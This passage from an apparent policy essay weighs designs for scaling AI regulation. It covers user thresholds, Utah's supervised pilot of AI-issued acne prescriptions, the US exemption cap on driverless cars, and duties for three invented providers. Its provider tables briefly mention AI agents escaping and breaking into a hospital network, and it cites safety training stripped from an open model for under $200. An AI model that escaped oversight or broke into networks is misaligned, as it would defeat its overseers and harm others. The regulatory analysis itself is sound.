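A company just above a threshold can try to drop below it on the day of the count. Suppose a chatbot company has 210,000 users and pays for the $2 million test every year. Shedding 11,000 users would cost it $220,000 a year in lost profit. If the duty ended as soon as the company fell below the threshold, the company would save a net $1.78 million a year.

The European Commission keeps a service in the DSA's strictest tier until it has been below the threshold for a full year. With the same delay, the chatbot company would lose $220,000 and still pay for the test that year, so a brief dip would gain it nothing. But if it stayed small, it would save the test's cost every year after that, so a delay does little to stop a company from shrinking for good.

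The delay is hardest on companies in trouble. If the chatbot fell from 210,000 users to 20,000, it would earn $400,000 a year, but the company would still have to pay for a $2 million test. The law could release a company early once its user count fell below, say, half the threshold, but still require it to keep its incident records, because a person harmed while the chatbot was popular may not find out until later.

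### Starting strict and loosening with evidence

All these designs require more of a provider as it grows. A regulator can also do the reverse by supervising the first uses most closely and limiting how many people a system can reach until it has a track record. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can work with an industry's regulator to adjust an existing rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments to adults in the state. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

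ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's safeguards. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The pilot ends after a year, on 5 October 2027.

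The table shows how much a run of clean cases can prove, using the same method as for the chatbot tests. It includes 250 cases because an earlier Utah pilot by the company Doctronic used that number.

| Cases with no failure | Failure rate excluded with 95% confidence | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% | 90% |
| 250 | Above about 1.2% | 78% |
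| 500 | Above about 0.6% | 61% |

A hundred cases without a failure would show that the system isn't grossly unsafe, but they would provide almost no evidence about a danger that affects one patient in 1,000. Even 500 cases would probably miss it. If there were no failures in those 500, the physician could rule out failure rates above about 0.6%. A single failure would raise that limit to just under 1%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble early ones and that the physician notices every failure, but a physician who approves a cream today can't see the rash it causes in three weeks.

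A rule for moving to the next stage needs to specify what counts as a serious error and how many are too many, as well as how many patients the system must treat first. "Clean" can't mean that the physician agrees with every prescription. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If the rate were exactly 96%, the physician would expect to reject four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of rejecting none would be about 1.7%. Some of those disagreements may be matters of taste.

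Checking weekly samples can be a slow way to find problems that the earlier reviews missed. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of them is dangerous, and a physician checks 10% of them. The physician would find a dangerous prescription about once every ten weeks, after roughly ten patients had received one. Patients might reveal the problem sooner by reporting incidents.

Early supervision also limits the damage from a bad system. Even if 3% of the first 100 prescriptions were wrong, that would be three bad prescriptions, and the physician could stop them. It is cheap enough for a startup too. If each review cost $30, reviewing 500 patients would cost $15,000. A legislator could extend the idea by setting a limit on each stage. If K is the largest acceptable number of failures in the next stage, and n cases have been clean, the next stage can have up to

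K × n / 3

patients. With K at 15, 100 clean cases would allow 500 more patients, and 500 clean cases would allow 2,500.

Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew drugs in that class on its own, and that about 10% of renewals would then be randomly selected for review. Counting each class separately is sensible because 250 safe renewals of one kind of drug are poor evidence about another. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) shows that 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board urged Utah to suspend the pilot, even though a physician was still reviewing every refill at the time.

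Nolla's contract with Utah adds protections that don't depend on patient numbers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output, and from changing the approved safety plan unless the state signs the change. The signature requirement matters because earlier cases could be poor evidence about a new version of the system.

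Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device and need federal review.

This arrangement suits products that make separate decisions an expert can check and whose mistakes do limited damage. It would be a bad way to find out whether a model helps people build biological weapons, because one failure could be catastrophic. It also slows down good products. If an AI doctor were safer than the available alternative, every patient turned away because of the limit would be worse off.

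### The cap on driverless cars

US law has long let NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from its safety standards. A car without a brake pedal has needed such an exemption. In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

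Unlike Utah's limits, the cap doesn't loosen as evidence accumulates. A manufacturer with two spotless years is held to the same 2,500 vehicles as a newcomer. It might need both years to show much about its cars' safety. If 2,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles annually. A year without a death would let the manufacturer rule out a rate above 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the US rate. A second year without a death would lower that upper bound to about the US rate.

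The cap also depends on the wrong feature, which is whether the car has manual controls. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet the standards without an exemption, so its maker can put any number on the road even though its driving software may be just as new.

By late 2026, the cap was likely to matter less even if nobody raised it. In June, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. If a car meets the standards without a pedal, its maker doesn't need an exemption for the missing pedal, so the cap doesn't apply.

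Regulators are working on performance rules that could serve the cap's purpose better. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. A rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget would seek comment on repeatable tests of driving skill and on ways to track safety results. If regulators drop the pedal requirement before the tests are in place, manufacturers will for a time face neither a volume limit nor a federal test of how well their cars drive.

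### Three providers

Three invented providers show how much the choice of design matters. A companion app has 80,000 monthly users, earns $1.6 million a year and runs on another company's model. An open-weight developer has spent $60 million on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It gives the model away, has no revenue and can't count its users. A laboratory spends $1.5 billion of investors' money a year and has trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. It has no customers, but its AI agents write code and run experiments inside the company.

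Suppose the law gives all three the same five duties, fitted to what each of them does.

| Duty | Companion app | Open-weight developer | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare use | 80,000 monthly users | Downloads, and why it can't count users | Tasks its agents perform |
| Test before first use | Replies to children and to users in crisis | Dangerous abilities, with safeguards removed | Dangerous abilities and attempts to escape |
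| Keep the system secure | Users' conversations | The model's parameters, until release | Parameters and agents' internet access |
| Report serious incidents | Harm to users | Any harm it learns about | Break-ins and escapes, even during tests |
| Review behaviour in use, more as use grows | A sample of conversations | Not possible for downloaded copies | A sample of agents' logs |

The amount of work would differ. At $10 of preventable harm per user, the companion app could justify spending up to $800,000 a year on safety, which is enough for a short test of its crisis replies but not for a $2 million test. The per-user estimate doesn't apply to the laboratory, which has no users, but if one of its agents broke into a hospital's network, the harm could far exceed the cost of a secure test environment.

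The next table shows which of the five duties would be missing if a law relied on one design alone.

| Design | Companion app | Open-weight developer | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million users, $500 million in revenue or 10²⁶ operations | All five | All five | All five |
| 10²⁵ operations | All five | Review in use | None, if the law covers internal use |
| $1 billion in AI research spending | All five | All five | None |
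| Close supervision of early users, with a cap | Few at first, but later samples may miss rare failures | Any duty after release | All five, unless the cap counts tasks |
| Light duties for all, and several triggers for heavier ones | None | Review in use | None |

The first row combines three thresholds, any of which would be enough to trigger duties, but it still covers no one. Alternative triggers help only if at least one is low enough or measures the right thing. China's draft rules would work better for the companion app, which would need an assessment at launch but not a second one until it reached 100,000 monthly users. Adding up use across all the apps that share a model would make the supplier test that model. But unless the app company had duties too, nobody would have to test the personality that the app's instructions give the model.

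The regulator could designate all three providers, but only if it knew they existed. The laboratory sells nothing and has no public website, so a compulsory declaration may be the regulator's only routine way to find it.

No design fully works for developers of open-weight models. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200 in computing, so testing the original model gives little information about the altered copies that people go on to use. Companies that host the model for others can at least review how it behaves on their own servers.
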